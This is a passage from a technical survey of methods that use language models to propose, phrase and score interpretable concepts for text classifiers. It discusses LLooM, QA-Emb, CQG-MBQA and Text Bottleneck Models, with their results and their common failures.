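Many of the descriptions are comparisons, such as "is longer in sentence length". These can rank two texts, but they need a cut-off to give a yes or no for a single text. The samples were also small, and GPT-3 sometimes described a quirk of one text. Each group had only five texts because GPT-3 could read just 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) at a time. Current models can read far more, so this limit matters much less now.

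### Finding themes in unlabelled documents

*Concept Induction* (2024) describes LLooM, a program that finds themes in a collection of unlabelled documents, where there are no labelled groups to contrast. GPT-3.5 picks out quotes from each document and condenses them into a few bullet points of five to eight words each. The program then groups bullet points with similar embeddings across all documents, so one document can contribute to several themes.

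GPT-4 then receives each group with a request for "unifying patterns". For each pattern, it writes a name of two to four words and a one-sentence prompt that tests whether a new text fits, and lists the numbers of the best examples. One result from social media posts about feminism was "Devaluation of men: Does the text example suggest that men are not valued?" Finally, a language model applies every test to every document. This step accounts for about 80% of the cost, which averaged $1.44 per run.

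LLooM includes the grouping step because GPT-4 tends to give broad answers when it reads the documents directly. For example, it might label a set of posts "feminism" when "men's critiques of feminism" would be more useful. To measure the benefit, the LLooM researchers counted how many human-identified themes each method recovered. On summaries of US Congress bills, LLooM recovered 74% of the themes, while GPT-4 Turbo, given the full summaries and the same final prompt, recovered 56%. On Wikipedia articles, the two were about equal (81% and 82%), possibly because GPT-4 Turbo had seen those articles and their topics in training.

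The researchers also had GPT-4 write paragraphs about 40 narrow themes, such as health insurance, which belonged to ten broad ones, such as healthcare. LLooM and GPT-4 Turbo both recovered 98% of the broad themes, but LLooM recovered 71% of the narrow ones and GPT-4 Turbo 55%. Grouping similar passages therefore seems to help mainly with finding narrow themes.

LLooM never uses labels, so it does not select for concepts that distinguish one label from another. "Social media involvement", another of its proposals for the feminism posts, may be accurate but useless for deciding which posts are toxic.

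### One format for every concept

The systems described so far mix different kinds of concepts. A vocabulary for hate speech might include both a topic ("personal threats") and a style ("irony or sarcasm"). *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper on hate speech and replies that oppose it, avoids this by using only adjectives, such as "derogatory", "sexist" and "conciliatory". The researchers argue that adjectives capture tone, intent and attitude the way people naturally describe them, and that readers can easily check whether one fits a text. Because every concept is an adjective, they could also use the same question for all of them. They asked Llama 3.1 whether the adjective described the text and used the probability of "yes" as a soft score.

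A language model did the scoring, but social scientists wrote the list, collecting adjectives from research on hate speech and then expanding the list with other experts. Across five datasets, the resulting model had an average macro-F1 of 0.685, compared with 0.713 for the best model trained without concepts.

Adjectives suit some labels better than others. Fifteen colleagues of the researchers looked at replies to hateful comments and rated the relevance of the five adjectives that had contributed most to each prediction. They judged 62% relevant for replies that used facts, but only 30% for those that used humour and 25% for those that asked a question. Questions may have scored low because few adjectives describe the act of asking one.

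A uniform format doesn't prevent redundancy either. When the researchers shuffled one adjective's scores among the texts, the predictions hardly got worse, except for "insulting" on one dataset of German posts. For most of the other adjectives, similar ones apparently provided the same information.

### Common failures

Many proposals are stereotypes: they describe a typical example of the label, whatever the text is about. One film critic was "perplexed" by a film's "astonishing lack of passion or uniqueness". CB-LLM classified the sentence as negative, and its top five concepts were:

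- poorly executed social commentary
- lack of believable consequences for character actions
- poorly executed voice-over narration
- unimpressive set design
- excessive runtime

The sentence mentions none of these. They are things that people often dislike about films, so they fit the label better than the review.

On Yelp, the list of business categories in the prompt made this worse. For a positive review of a Cirque du Soleil show in Las Vegas, the top concepts included "Engaging podcasts", "Quick and easy setup" and "Thorough examinations". These make sense for the media, electronics and medical categories, but not for a circus show. Scoring by embedding similarity probably contributed too, since a more careful scorer would have given "Thorough examinations" a zero for this review.

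Other concepts restate the class name. Sun and colleagues print explanations for three DBpedia entries, about a plant, a building and a composer. All 15 of the ChatGPT-generated concepts in these explanations contain the name of the correct class or, in the composer's case, "artist", such as "The plant's contribution to biodiversity" and "The artist's enduring legacy". A reader learns that the entry is about an artist because it discusses things about an artist. The fault is partly the researchers', because their own samples for this label included "the artist's name" and "the artist's works".

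Near-duplicates are common too. For a review that called a film "a very witty take on change, risk and romance", CB-LLM's top five included both "Touching and heartfelt moments" and "Unforgettable and heartwarming moments". LLooM produced 20 concepts for the feminism posts, including "Gender inequality" and "Gender inequality and discrimination". A member of the research team merged those that overlapped in meaning, leaving ten groups.

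A missing concept is the hardest failure to notice. A prompt that names only "spam" may produce "urgent requests" and "prize offers", which are reasonable guesses, but it contains no information about how strongly links predict the label in a particular dataset. In 2026, Ranjbar and colleagues similarly warned that the concept sets of recent text systems may be incomplete or poorly matched to the task. Showing the model texts helps, but a sample can miss things too. In a single run on up to 200 of the 496 feminism posts, LLooM produced no concept for economic inequality, although an older method that groups texts by similarity found a cluster of posts about pay.

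### What simple filters catch and miss

Tan and colleagues asked a language model for concepts, an idea they borrowed from Label-free Concept Bottleneck Models (2023), an image system that then deletes unsuitable proposals. The usual rules for deletion, which also come from work on images, remove concepts that are too long, too similar to a label or too similar to another concept. These rules take little compute because they need only the wording of the concepts and labels.

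A length limit removes rambling proposals and those that combine several ideas, but it can also remove specific concepts, which tend to be longer. For example, a limit of 30 characters would delete LLooM's "Men's perception of unfair treatment" and keep "Engaging podcasts".

The second rule deletes any concept whose embedding is too close to that of a label. This should remove "sports events and achievements" as a concept for sports news. It is less likely to remove "Poorly executed voice-over narration", which is mostly about narration, even though its first two words express the negative verdict that the model is supposed to explain. The rule can also delete useful concepts, such as "The genus or family of plant", which contains the class name but describes something botanical entries do state.

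The third rule compares concepts with each other and keeps only one from each close pair. It works well for "Gender inequality" and its longer near-duplicate. But embeddings often place opposite views of the same subject close together, so a strict threshold could merge "Negative portrayal of feminists" with "Recognition of feminist intelligence". A loose threshold would leave pairs that use different words but apply to the same texts, which might include "Overpriced" and "Excessive fees". Finding those pairs requires scoring both concepts on real texts and checking whether the scores rise and fall together.

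None of these rules can add a missing concept or check whether a concept occurs in the data. Tan and colleagues' frequency rule does check this, and it would probably have removed "Engaging podcasts" from a restaurant vocabulary. But it can also remove a rare concept that determines a reviewer's opinion when it does appear. "Kids-friendly" failed the test because 93.2% of the restaurant reviews didn't mention the subject, but 551 reviews did, and it may have mattered more than the food to a parent with a toddler.

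## What changes when concepts are phrased as questions?

Many of the concepts that language models propose are short labels, such as "Overpriced", so whoever scores a text has to decide what the label covers. Phrasing the concept as a question settles part of this in advance.

A restaurant owner who wants a concept for slow service could write it as the topic "service", the phrase "mentions slow service", or the question "Does the reviewer complain about waiting?" The table applies all three to invented sentences. "Service" uses CEBaB's scale of +1, 0 and −1, and the other two are 1 for yes and 0 for no.

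| Sentence | "Service" | "Mentions slow service" | "Does the reviewer complain about waiting?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends had warned us about slow service, but our food came in ten minutes. | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| The mains took an hour, which gave us time to enjoy the sunset. | 0 or −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Queuing outside for 40 minutes was miserable, but the staff were lovely. | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Our waiter was rude. | −1 | 0 | 0 |

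The first reviewer mentions slow service only to say that it didn't happen, so with the phrase as the concept, praise for a fast kitchen gets the same score as a complaint about a slow one. The question avoids this because only a complaint about waiting satisfies it. It also covers complaints about the queue outside, which the owner may not think of as service.

The question still leaves some cases ambiguous. "We waited an hour" could be a complaint or a plain report, and deciding which would require a fuller scoring rule, like those Ludan and colleagues write for each concept.

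### Hidden assumptions and double questions

Some questions contain a presupposition, which is an assumption that may be false. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025), a study of loaded political questions, gives the example of asking whether Anna has skipped school again, which presupposes that she has done it before. Verbs such as "regret", "realise" and "find out" also introduce presuppositions. Asking whether Thomas has found out that Anna skipped school presupposes that she did.

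Presuppositions in questions make "no" ambiguous. For "Does the reviewer forgive the slow service?", the answer is "no" for a review by an angry customer who waited an hour, and probably also for one by a happy customer who got their food at once. The two reviews then get the same score on this concept, although they describe opposite experiences.

A language model could object to the question, but *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) found that models often fail to do so when the question contains political misinformation. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) tested several methods of making models more suspicious on four benchmarks, and found that better rejection of false presuppositions consistently came with worse answers to sound questions. This happened because the fact-checking step often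 rejected assumptions that it merely couldn't verify. Both studies used questions about the world rather than about a supplied text, so we don't know how large the problem is for concept scoring. It is easier to rewrite the question so that it assumes nothing about the meal, as in "Does the reviewer describe slow service?" or "Does the reviewer excuse a fault?"

Compound questions cause a similar ambiguity. A "no" to "Was the food cold and the waiter rude?" could mean that the food wasn't cold, that the waiter wasn't rude, or both. With "or" instead of "and", a "yes" leaves it unclear whether the problem was the food, the waiter, or both. An "or" is harmless when it joins words that mean nearly the same thing, as in "a location or place".

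Language models readily write compound questions, partly because doing so is an easy way to satisfy a prompt. In *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked a model for questions that were true of one group of texts and false of another. In early tests, the model tended to join two conditions instead of finding a deeper difference, so they told it to avoid "and" and "or" unless necessary. *DecomposeRL* (2026), a system that learns to break a claim into questions for checking, uses a second model to judge whether each question really is a question, has a single focus, avoids conjunctions, and is verifiable and grounded. The share of these criteria it meets becomes part of the training reward.

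### "No" and "not mentioned"

A yes/no format also can't record that a text doesn't mention a topic. This matters when the question is about the thing the text describes rather than the text itself. If a restaurant review never mentions noise, the correct answer to "Does the reviewer complain about noise?" is "no", but the review doesn't contain the answer to "Was the restaurant noisy?"

In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, Murin (2026) measured how unstable this boundary is. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano, read hospital discharge summaries and filled in 17 items, such as whether the patient had shock, with "yes", "no" or "not documented". Murin wrote the instructions in three ways: as continuous prose, as a request to quote evidence first, and as a questionnaire with a separate question for each item.

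On 6,500 summaries, the smaller model answered differently under two versions of the instructions 24,523 times. Only 1.9% of these disagreements were between "yes" and "no", while 68.6% were between "no" and "not documented", and nearly all the rest were between "yes" and "not documented". Merging "no" with "not documented" therefore removed more than two thirds of the disagreements.

With three possible answers, the large model was no more consistent than the small one. Typical agreement between versions (Cohen's kappa) was 0.69 for the small model and 0.68 for the large one. Merging "ruled out" and "not mentioned" into one answer raised agreement to 0.81 and 0.91. The large model was therefore more consistent about whether something was present, but not about whether the doctor had ruled it out or just not written about it. Murin had no human labels, so these figures measure consistency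 and not accuracy.

Merging "unknown" and "normal" into one answer is safe only if the difference doesn't affect the decision. Vera Zúñiga tested this in *Unknown is not normal* (2026) on 1,200 synthetic emergency cases and six medical risk scores, with Claude Haiku 4.5 reading the notes. One system kept "unknown" as a separate answer and asked a simulated doctor for missing facts that could change the patient's risk category. It chose the right category in 99.4% of cases. When the same system treated missing findings as normal, accuracy fell to 91.2%, and the share of patients placed in too low a risk category rose from 0.1% to 8.5%.

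The system decides what to ask by computing the range of scores that are still possible. For example, a patient with chest pain may have 2 points on a scale where 0 to 3 means low risk and 4 to 6 means moderate risk. If a blood test worth up to 2 points is missing, the total could be anything from 2 to 4, so the result could change the risk category. If the patient has 0 points, even the worst result leaves the risk low, so the system doesn't ask.

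The same calculation works for the restaurant model from the first section. Its total for the review with the superb pasta and the rude waiter was 1.5, with noise unknown. Noise has a weight of 0.5, so the total could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.0, and the prediction is "positive" across that range. If the reviewer had also said nothing about the food, the range would be −3.0 to 2.0 and the label would be uncertain. But silence in a review can be evidence, since a diner who hated the food would probably have said so.

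### Small changes in wording

Survey researchers have known for decades that people answer differently when the wording or order of questions changes. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) compares language models to survey respondents in this respect. In its tests on business texts, choices such as how to define the concept, how to phrase the prompt and which model to use shifted results by 12 to 85 percentage points.

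Murin's study measures the effect of phrasing separately from that of the model. For each summary, GPT-5.4 and a smaller model chose one main reason for admission from 47 options. Changing the phrasing changed GPT-5.4's choice for about one summary in eight and the smaller model's for about three in ten. Switching models while keeping the same prompt changed the choice for almost half of the summaries. Keeping the choices consistent therefore requires using the same model as well as the same wording.

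*What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) reports that prompts with the same meaning produced different labels, especially for "soft" concepts, which depend more on interpretation than on facts. "Is the reviewer being sarcastic?" is probably more sensitive to rewording than "Does the reviewer mention a price?" The paper recommends testing a set of phrasings and treating the label as a distribution over them.

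Soft scores are also sensitive to the answer scale. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) found that scores for the same text varied with the design of the rating scale. Toxicity scores varied most, and they depended on whether the scale included negative numbers. Adding a rubric to the prompt did not make the scores more stable, but more reasoning effort did in some open models. Even a small shift can change the category if the score is near a cut-off. A move from 0.30 to 0.36 can turn "not toxic" into "moderately toxic", while a move from 0.70 to 0.95 may leave the category unchanged.

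### QA-Emb: predicting brain responses with questions

The answers to a list of yes/no questions can describe a text well. *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (Benara, Singh and colleagues, 2024) introduces QA-Emb, a method that asks a language model a fixed list of such questions about a text and records each "yes" as 1 and each "no" as 0. The resulting numbers form an embedding of the text, and the meaning of each number is given by its question.

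One study used questions about text to predict brain activity. Three people had listened to more than 20 hours of podcast stories in an fMRI scanner, which measures activity in about 100,000 small regions of the brain called voxels. For each moment of a story, two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, answered every question about the ten preceding words. A linear regression then predicted each voxel's response from the answers.

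GPT-4 wrote 674 questions in response to six prompts. The first three asked for varied questions about the meaning of texts or about first-person stories. The fourth asked for properties that matter according to neuroscience and psychology, the fifth included sentences from the stories and a list of questions already asked, and the last requested more variety. Adding the questions from the last three prompts to the 376 from the first three raised the average test correlation between predicted and measured responses only from 0.111 to 0.116.

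The researchers then pruned the list with elastic net, a form of regression that sets many weights to zero. For S03, one of the three participants, a model with 29 questions reached a mean test correlation of 0.122. An older interpretable model with 985 features, each based on how words occur together with a particular word, reached 0.118 for the same person. These correlations are low partly because they average over the whole brain, including areas that have little to do with language.

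The 29 questions show some of the faults described above. Sixteen contain "or", including the one with the largest weight, "Is the sentence expressing skepticism or disbelief towards something or someone?" Three are about dialogue. The last two differ only in whether "mention" or "reference" comes before "a specific location or place". Their importance is 0.547 and 0.545, relative to 1 for the top question. If both capture the same thing, the regression has split its weight between them, and a reader who looks at only one will underestimate how much places matter.

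The method also depends on the models answering questions correctly. Benara and colleagues tested them on tasks like those Zhong and colleagues had collected, such as recognising spam or sports news. Accuracy was fairly high on average but close to chance for "Is the input about math research?" The negative examples came from other quantitative fields and were full of numbers and notation, so the models answered "yes" to most of them. The question doesn't specify whether a statistics paper, for example, counts as math research.

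A follow-up by Singh, Antonello and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience*, gives stronger evidence that such questions can work. They started with 606 questions, some written by people and the rest by GPT-4, and selected 35. The 2024 method was 7% less accurate than the best model built on the internal numbers of a LLaMA language model. The new method was on average 12% more accurate than the LLaMA-based model it was compared with, in a test that included five people whose data was not used to choose the questions.

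Singh and colleagues also tested whether the questions captured what their wording suggests. This is a more demanding test than prediction, because a badly named concept can still predict well. They measured one participant's responses to stories in which each paragraph emphasised one question, such as whether the text mentions a location. For 33 of the 35 questions, the response pattern correlated positively with the weights the model had learned. The average correlation was only 0.16 over the whole cortex but 0.43 in the best-predicted 1% of voxels, where 8 of the 35 correlations were individually significant.

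### CQG-MBQA: questions that separate groups of texts

Sun, Huang and colleagues (a different team from the one behind CB-LLM) argue that questions written from a few example texts are often too generic, so the answer is "yes" for too many texts. Their method, CQG-MBQA, instead generates questions that distinguish one group of texts from others. In their example, the goal is to separate whales and dolphins from sharks and rays, giraffes and deer, and eagles and hawks. "Does it live in water?" fails because sharks also live in water, and "Is it a mammal?" fails because giraffes are also mammals, but a question about using echolocation to hunt works.

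The method has four steps:

1. An algorithm sorts 6.8 million texts into 5,000 clusters of similar texts, using ordinary text embeddings.
2. For each cluster, GPT-4o mini receives 6 texts from inside it, 18 from the three nearest clusters and 18 from elsewhere. It writes ten questions that should get "yes" only for the first six.
3. The model answers each question for ten further texts, which gives the question a quality score.
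4. The program keeps up to four of the best questions per cluster and drops any whose wording is too similar to one already kept. This left 9,614 questions.

The quality score is the share of "yes" answers inside the cluster minus the share outside it:

quality = (yes answers inside ÷ texts inside) − (yes answers outside ÷ texts outside)

Sun, Huang and colleagues use five texts from inside, three from neighbouring clusters and two from further away. Suppose that one cluster contains complaints about waiting in restaurants and its neighbours contain other restaurant reviews (the counts are invented):

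| Question | Yes inside (of 5) | Yes nearby (of 3) | Yes far away (of 2) | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the reviewer complain about waiting? | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4/5 − 1/5 = 0.6 |
| Is the text about a restaurant? | 5 | 3 | 0 | 5/5 − 3/5 = 0.4 |

The second question fits every text in the cluster but scores lower because it also fits neighbouring texts. With so few texts, one different answer changes the score by 0.2. Like LLooM, the method ignores labels, so a question that perfectly identifies a cluster that mixes happy and unhappy diners may be useless for predicting their ratings.

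CQG-MBQA's similarity scores had an average correlation of 0.776 with human judgements across seven datasets. Questions written in the style of QA-Emb reached 0.652, and the best ordinary embedding reached 0.859. The comparison used an adapted version of only one of QA-Emb's six prompts, so it may understate how well QA-Emb can perform.

Answering thousands of questions about every text is expensive. Sun, Huang and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o mini would cost $244,551 to answer 10,000 questions about each of 8.8 million articles. They trained a small network to predict GPT-4o mini's answers from a text embedding, for about $41. The network's predictions matched 96% of GPT-4o mini's answers on test texts, but most of those answers were "no". Only 74% of the network's "yes" predictions matched. This is a serious weakness because explanations consist of the questions that got a "yes".

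### Broad and narrow questions

To explain why two texts are similar, CQG-MBQA lists the questions that got "yes" for both. Sun, Huang and colleagues call the length of this list the cognitive load. On the similarity datasets, it averaged 1,467 questions per pair of texts with QA-Emb-style questions and 449 with CQG-MBQA, which is probably still more than anyone would read.

Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, shorten the list by replacing narrow questions with broader ones. They sort the same texts into 40 large clusters, then split each cluster into about five parts and repeat the split twice more, for four levels in total. Using the contrastive method at every level gives 861 questions at the second level, 3,462 at the third and 13,914 at the fourth.

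Each question then gets a parent, a broader question one level up. A language model rewrites the questions as statements, and a second model estimates how likely the narrow statement is to imply each broad one from the parent cluster. The broad question whose statement is most likely to be implied becomes the parent. For example, "The reviewer complains about waiting for the bill" implies "The reviewer complains about the service". If two reviews share five narrow complaints about service, the reader might see only the broad one instead of all five.

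More and narrower questions improve the embeddings, but how much depends on the task. The table gives the scores on a 100-point scale, using a different measure for each task:

| Level | Questions | Judging similarity | Grouping texts | Finding relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 861 | 74.3 | 32.6 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 3,462 | 78.8 | 36.9 | 27.3 |
| 4 | 13,914 | 79.3 | 38.0 | 31.6 |

Going from the third level to the fourth quadruples the number of questions but hardly helps with judging similarity. It helps more with finding documents, perhaps because a search for low blood pressure needs finer distinctions than whether a document is about health.

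These levels differ in both the number of questions and their granularity. To separate the two, Oda and colleagues drew random samples of narrow questions, equal in number to the broad ones. Broad questions then tended to judge similarity better, especially when there were few of them, but only when a "yes" required at least 70% confidence from the network. With a threshold of 30%, there was little difference. This is probably because narrow questions get "no" for almost every text under a strict threshold, so a small sample of them provides little information about any particular text. Random sampling is also a weak baseline, because someone building a vocabulary for restaurant reviews would choose the narrow questions that matter for those reviews. The experiment doesn't test narrow questions chosen this way.

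The links between levels are also imperfect. For many pairs of levels, just over two thirds of the narrow questions probably implied the broad question that replaced them. In one published example, "Is the information provided related to health or medical conditions?" becomes "Does the article discuss physical or anatomical concepts?" An article about health insurance would fit the first question but not the second. The same example includes the question "Is there an absence of alarming or unsafe conditions in the description?" It got a "yes" for a one-line search query about low blood pressure, which describes no conditions. A negative question like this gets a "yes" when the text doesn't mention the subject, and that answer can enter the explanation.

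The reading load wouldn't reveal either problem because it only counts questions. Three vague questions count as a lighter load than six specific ones, even if they take longer to understand. Oda and colleagues checked only a sample of their questions by hand and write that a fuller human evaluation is still needed.

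## Does showing the language model the classifier's errors improve the list?

A language model that proposes concepts only once can miss an important concept without anyone noticing. One remedy is to train a classifier on the first few concepts, collect the texts it handles badly, and ask the language model for a concept that would help with them.

Ludan and colleagues built such a system, Text Bottleneck Models (TBM), in 2023. It starts with no concepts and makes 30 attempts, each to add one concept. GPT-4 (the June 2023 version) proposes the concepts and scores the texts, and a linear or logistic regression predicts the label from the scores.

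### The concept record

GPT-4 has to fill in the same six fields for every concept. The prompt shows it three samples, including the "build quality" concept from the first section. Another sample is for detecting scam emails:

| Field | Content (shortened) |
|---|---|
| Name | Extremely generous offer |
| Description | An offer that seems too good to be true, such as large gains for little risk or effort |
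| Question | What type of offer does the text describe? |
| Possible answers | Extremely generous offer, ordinary offer, no offer, uncertain |
| Answer guide | An ordinary offer, for example, is a normal discount or a fair trade |
| Scores | Extremely generous +1, ordinary −2, none −1, uncertain 0 |

Whoever writes the record fixes part of the classifier before training begins by choosing the scores. The regression learns one weight w for the concept, so the four answers contribute w, −2w, −w and 0. An email with no offer therefore always falls between one with a generous offer and one with an ordinary offer. If emails without an offer turned out to be the safest, no value of w could make the classifier rank them that way.

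### Finding texts that the concepts can't separate

The paper's main example is a vocabulary with only "atmosphere" and "food quality". One diner gave three stars and wrote "Great food and ambiance, but quite limited choices on the menu". Another gave five stars and praised the food, the atmosphere and the variety of choices.

| Review | Stars | Atmosphere | Food quality | Menu variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
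| Limited choices | 3 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Everything excellent | 5 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

With only the first two concepts, the reviews have identical scores, so the regression predicts the same rating for both, whatever its weights. Its best single prediction is four stars, which is off by one star for each review. Adding "menu variety" with a weight of 1 changes the predictions to 4 − 1 = 3 and 4 + 1 = 5.

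To find such cases, TBM takes each training text, looks up the ten texts with the most similar concept scores, and averages the prediction error over that group. A high average suggests that the current concepts don't capture some difference between the texts in the group. Averaging also reduces the influence of a single odd review among well-predicted neighbours. The 20 texts with the highest averages go into the next prompt. The first prompt uses random texts because there are no scores yet. If the prompt becomes too long, the program drops texts with the most common label first to keep the labels varied.

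A concept that separates one difficult pair may still matter little overall. Ludan, Lyu and colleagues show the weights for a restaurant model in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Classification with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, the first version of the paper. The variety concept has a weight of 0.088, compared with 0.275 for food quality. Going from "low variety" to "wide variety" therefore raises the predicted rating by about 0.18 stars, far less than the two-star difference between the reviews in the example.

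### From proposal to acceptance

Each attempt to add a concept then has four steps:

1. **Proposal.** GPT-4 receives a description of the task, the difficult texts with their correct labels, and lists of the concepts accepted and rejected so far. It has to write a record for a concept that is distinct from these. The prompt doesn't include the classifier's predictions, so GPT-4 sees which texts are difficult but not how the classifier got them wrong.
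2. **Refinement.** A second prompt looks for faults such as overlapping answers, missing answers, vague guides and leading questions. One of its examples changes "Is the product expensive?" to "How does the reviewer describe the cost of the product?"
3. **Scoring.** GPT-4 quotes passages that support each possible answer and then chooses one.
4. **Acceptance.** The program retrains the regression with the new concept c added to the current set C. It then compares the old and new models on 100 random training texts and keeps the concept only if performance improves by more than a threshold γ:

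performance(C + c) − performance(C) > γ

The paper doesn't give the value of γ. This matters because a low threshold admits concepts that help only by luck, while a high one rejects useful concepts that rarely apply.

### Results on 12 datasets

Ludan and colleagues tested TBM on 12 datasets, most of which had 250 training texts and 250 test texts. The table compares TBM with two systems that use no concepts: GPT-4 with up to ten examples in the prompt, and GPT-3.5 after further training on the same task. The first nine rows give accuracy, and the last three give mean squared error, where lower is better.

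| Dataset | TBM | GPT-4, ten examples | Trained GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 91.6% | 91.2% | 91.6% |
| Amazon reviews | 97.2% | 98.0% | 96.4% |
| Sentiment of poems | 80.0% | 62.8% | 82.0% |
| Natural language inference | 86.4% | 86.8% | 86.4% |
| News topics | 86.0% | 90.8% | 90.4% |
| Patent categories | 46.4% | 47.4% | 60.4% |
| Purpose of citations | 72.4% | 68.8% | 76.4% |
| Fake news | 75.5% | 84.2% | 95.0% |
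| Partisan news | 80.4% | 80.8% | 85.2% |
| Restaurant ratings (error) | 0.367 | 0.272 | 0.300 |
| Yelp ratings (error) | 0.467 | 0.412 | 0.400 |
| Hate speech score (error) | 1.179 | 1.666 | 1.079 |

On the three sentiment datasets with accuracy scores, TBM averages 89.6%, close to the trained GPT-3.5's 90.0%. On the six classification tasks that aren't about sentiment, it averages 74.5% against GPT-3.5's 82.3%, and the gap is widest for fake news.

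Ludan and colleagues suggest that sentiment divides into parts that add up, such as food and service. In fake news, whether a claim is accurate may depend on when someone made it, and a weighted sum can't represent one concept changing the meaning of another. The scores were also less reliable for fake news. When students from a graduate AI class answered the same concept questions, GPT-4's answers matched theirs 89% of the time for the typical restaurant concept, compared with 55% for fake news. GPT-4 had no outside source to consult for the fake news concept "fact checking", but it still asserted that a text could pass this check.

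These results don't show that giving the language model the difficult texts improved the list. GPT-4 does the scoring in TBM and reaches 91.2% on film reviews without any concepts, so much of TBM's accuracy may come from having a capable scorer. The paper doesn't test a version that makes 30 proposals without seeing the difficult texts.

### The authors' audit

Three of the paper's authors checked the concepts for six of the datasets and settled disagreements by majority vote. On average, they found these faults:

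| Fault | Share of concepts |
|---|---|
| Redundant, given the other concepts | 25% |
| Leaky | 15% |
| Harder to judge than the label itself | 9% |
| Subjective | 6% |
| Irrelevant to the task | 1% |

The concepts for poems had high rates of almost every fault except irrelevance, and those for hate speech were mainly redundant. GPT-4 almost always found concepts relevant to the label, but the list often contained them already. The auditors had built the system, so they may have judged it leniently.

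One printed prompt for fake news shows how this happens. Its accepted concepts already include "misleading information", "misleading language", "non-credible sources" and "unverified sources", and its rejected concepts, which GPT-4 should avoid imitating, include "misleading headlines". GPT-4 still proposes "misleading information in the title".

Leaky concepts stay in the list because they predict the label so well, so a better score can come with a less informative explanation. Ludan and colleagues ran TBM five times on the restaurant data and got errors of 0.43, 0.48, 0.29, 0.36 and 0.48. The two runs with the lowest errors both contained concepts that restated the label, such as "overall restaurant quality". In the restaurant model from the first version of the paper, the concept with the largest weight (0.454) is "customer recommendation", which is also close to restating whether the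 rating is high.

### Why error-driven lists grow redundant and fit noise

A classifier can get a text wrong for at least four reasons. The vocabulary may lack a concept, as in the menu example. The language model may have scored an existing concept wrongly. The label may be arbitrary, since another diner might have given the same meal an extra star. Or the concepts may interact in a way that a weighted sum can't express. Only the first problem calls for a new concept, but TBM requests one every time.

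Scoring errors appear even in the paper's diagram. A reviewer wrote that everyone at a family brunch was happy with the food, but that the ambiance was not as expected. The review gets 0 for food quality and −1 for value for money, although it doesn't mention the price.

Suppose that mistakes like this lead to a poor prediction. GPT-4 then sees a positive review that the classifier handles badly and may propose "enjoyment of the meal". This measures nearly the same thing as food quality, but GPT-4 may score it correctly where it got food quality wrong. Two imperfect measurements of one property are usually more accurate together than either alone, so the regression improves and the redundant concept passes the test. It would be better to rewrite the scoring guide for food quality, but TBM never revisits an accepted concept. Feng and colleagues make the same criticism of error-driven proposals,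 and add that the language model sees only a few misclassified texts in each round.

Repeated testing also lets in concepts that appear to help only by chance. If a useless concept has a 5% chance of appearing to improve the model by more than γ, the chance that at least one of 30 useless proposals passes is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. Testing on the training texts makes this worse, because a regression can nearly always use an extra number to fit those texts slightly better.

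Ludan and colleagues saw this when they cut the restaurant training set to 50 reviews. In all three runs, performance on new reviews improved until TBM had about five concepts and then declined. One run added "menu misrepresentation", a concept that appeared in none of the five runs with 250 reviews. The weights also become less stable with so few reviews, so even sensible concepts can make predictions worse.

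More training texts would help, but they were expensive to score. Sun and colleagues, who built CB-LLM, attribute TBM's small datasets to its need for several GPT-4 queries per text. *ClinStructor* (2025) makes a similar criticism and describes a system for medical notes that extracts all its features in one step instead.

### Revising the whole list

TBM can only add concepts. Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026), in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, describe a method that can also remove them. Claude Haiku 4.5 writes ten yes/no features and answers them for every text, and a logistic regression predicts the label. Over up to 15 rounds, the model receives three kinds of feedback and writes a new list of ten:

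- **Errors:** which labels the classifier confuses most often, with examples of misclassified texts.
- **Activation rates:** how often each feature gets a "yes" within each label. If "contains exclamation marks" is true of 30% of angry comments and 32% of joyful ones (invented figures), it does little to separate them.
- **Ablations:** how much accuracy changes when the program removes one feature. The prompt marks each feature as essential, useful or unnecessary on this basis.

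The features with the largest weights stay on the list word for word, and the language model replaces the others. The new list replaces the old one only if it has higher accuracy in five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly trains the regression on four fifths of the training texts and tests it on the rest. Otherwise, the next prompt includes the rejected list as an example to avoid.

Ablations test directly for redundant features. If two features provide the same information, removing either one barely changes accuracy, so the prompt marks both as unnecessary. But replacing both at once would lose that information. Testing the new list as a whole offers some protection, because the old list stays in place if accuracy falls.

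Butler and colleagues tried the method on news topics (AG News), online comments with seven emotion labels (GoEmotions), and credit records, where the task was to predict whether a borrower was at risk of default. The credit records are numbers written out as text, so they are a weaker test of whether the method works on ordinary prose.

| Method | AG News | GoEmotions | Credit risk |
|---|---|---|---|
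| First list, no feedback | 82.7% | 34.7% | 65.3% |
| Evolved list | 81.3% | 41.0% | 69.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 choosing the label directly | 89.7% | 38.7% | 50.7% |

The first list already draws on labelled examples, so the first two rows compare a list written from data with one revised after feedback. Feedback helped on emotions and credit risk but not on news topics. Butler and colleagues attribute this difference to how much a model can infer from the label names. A model can easily guess what sports news contains, but it can't infer from "anger" how the annotators separated anger from disgust, or from "at risk" how much debt is too much.

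On credit risk, Claude Haiku 4.5 did little better than guessing when it chose the label directly. It marked 77% to 85% of the borrowers as at risk, although only half were. The evolved list instead uses cut-offs such as "Net Fraction Of Revolving Burden > 40", which is based on how much of their available credit borrowers are using. A credit officer can check or dispute each cut-off. However, ordinary software can also find cut-offs in numerical data, and the comparison doesn't include a model trained directly on the original numbers. The result shows an improvement over the first list, but it doesn't show that the task requires a language model.

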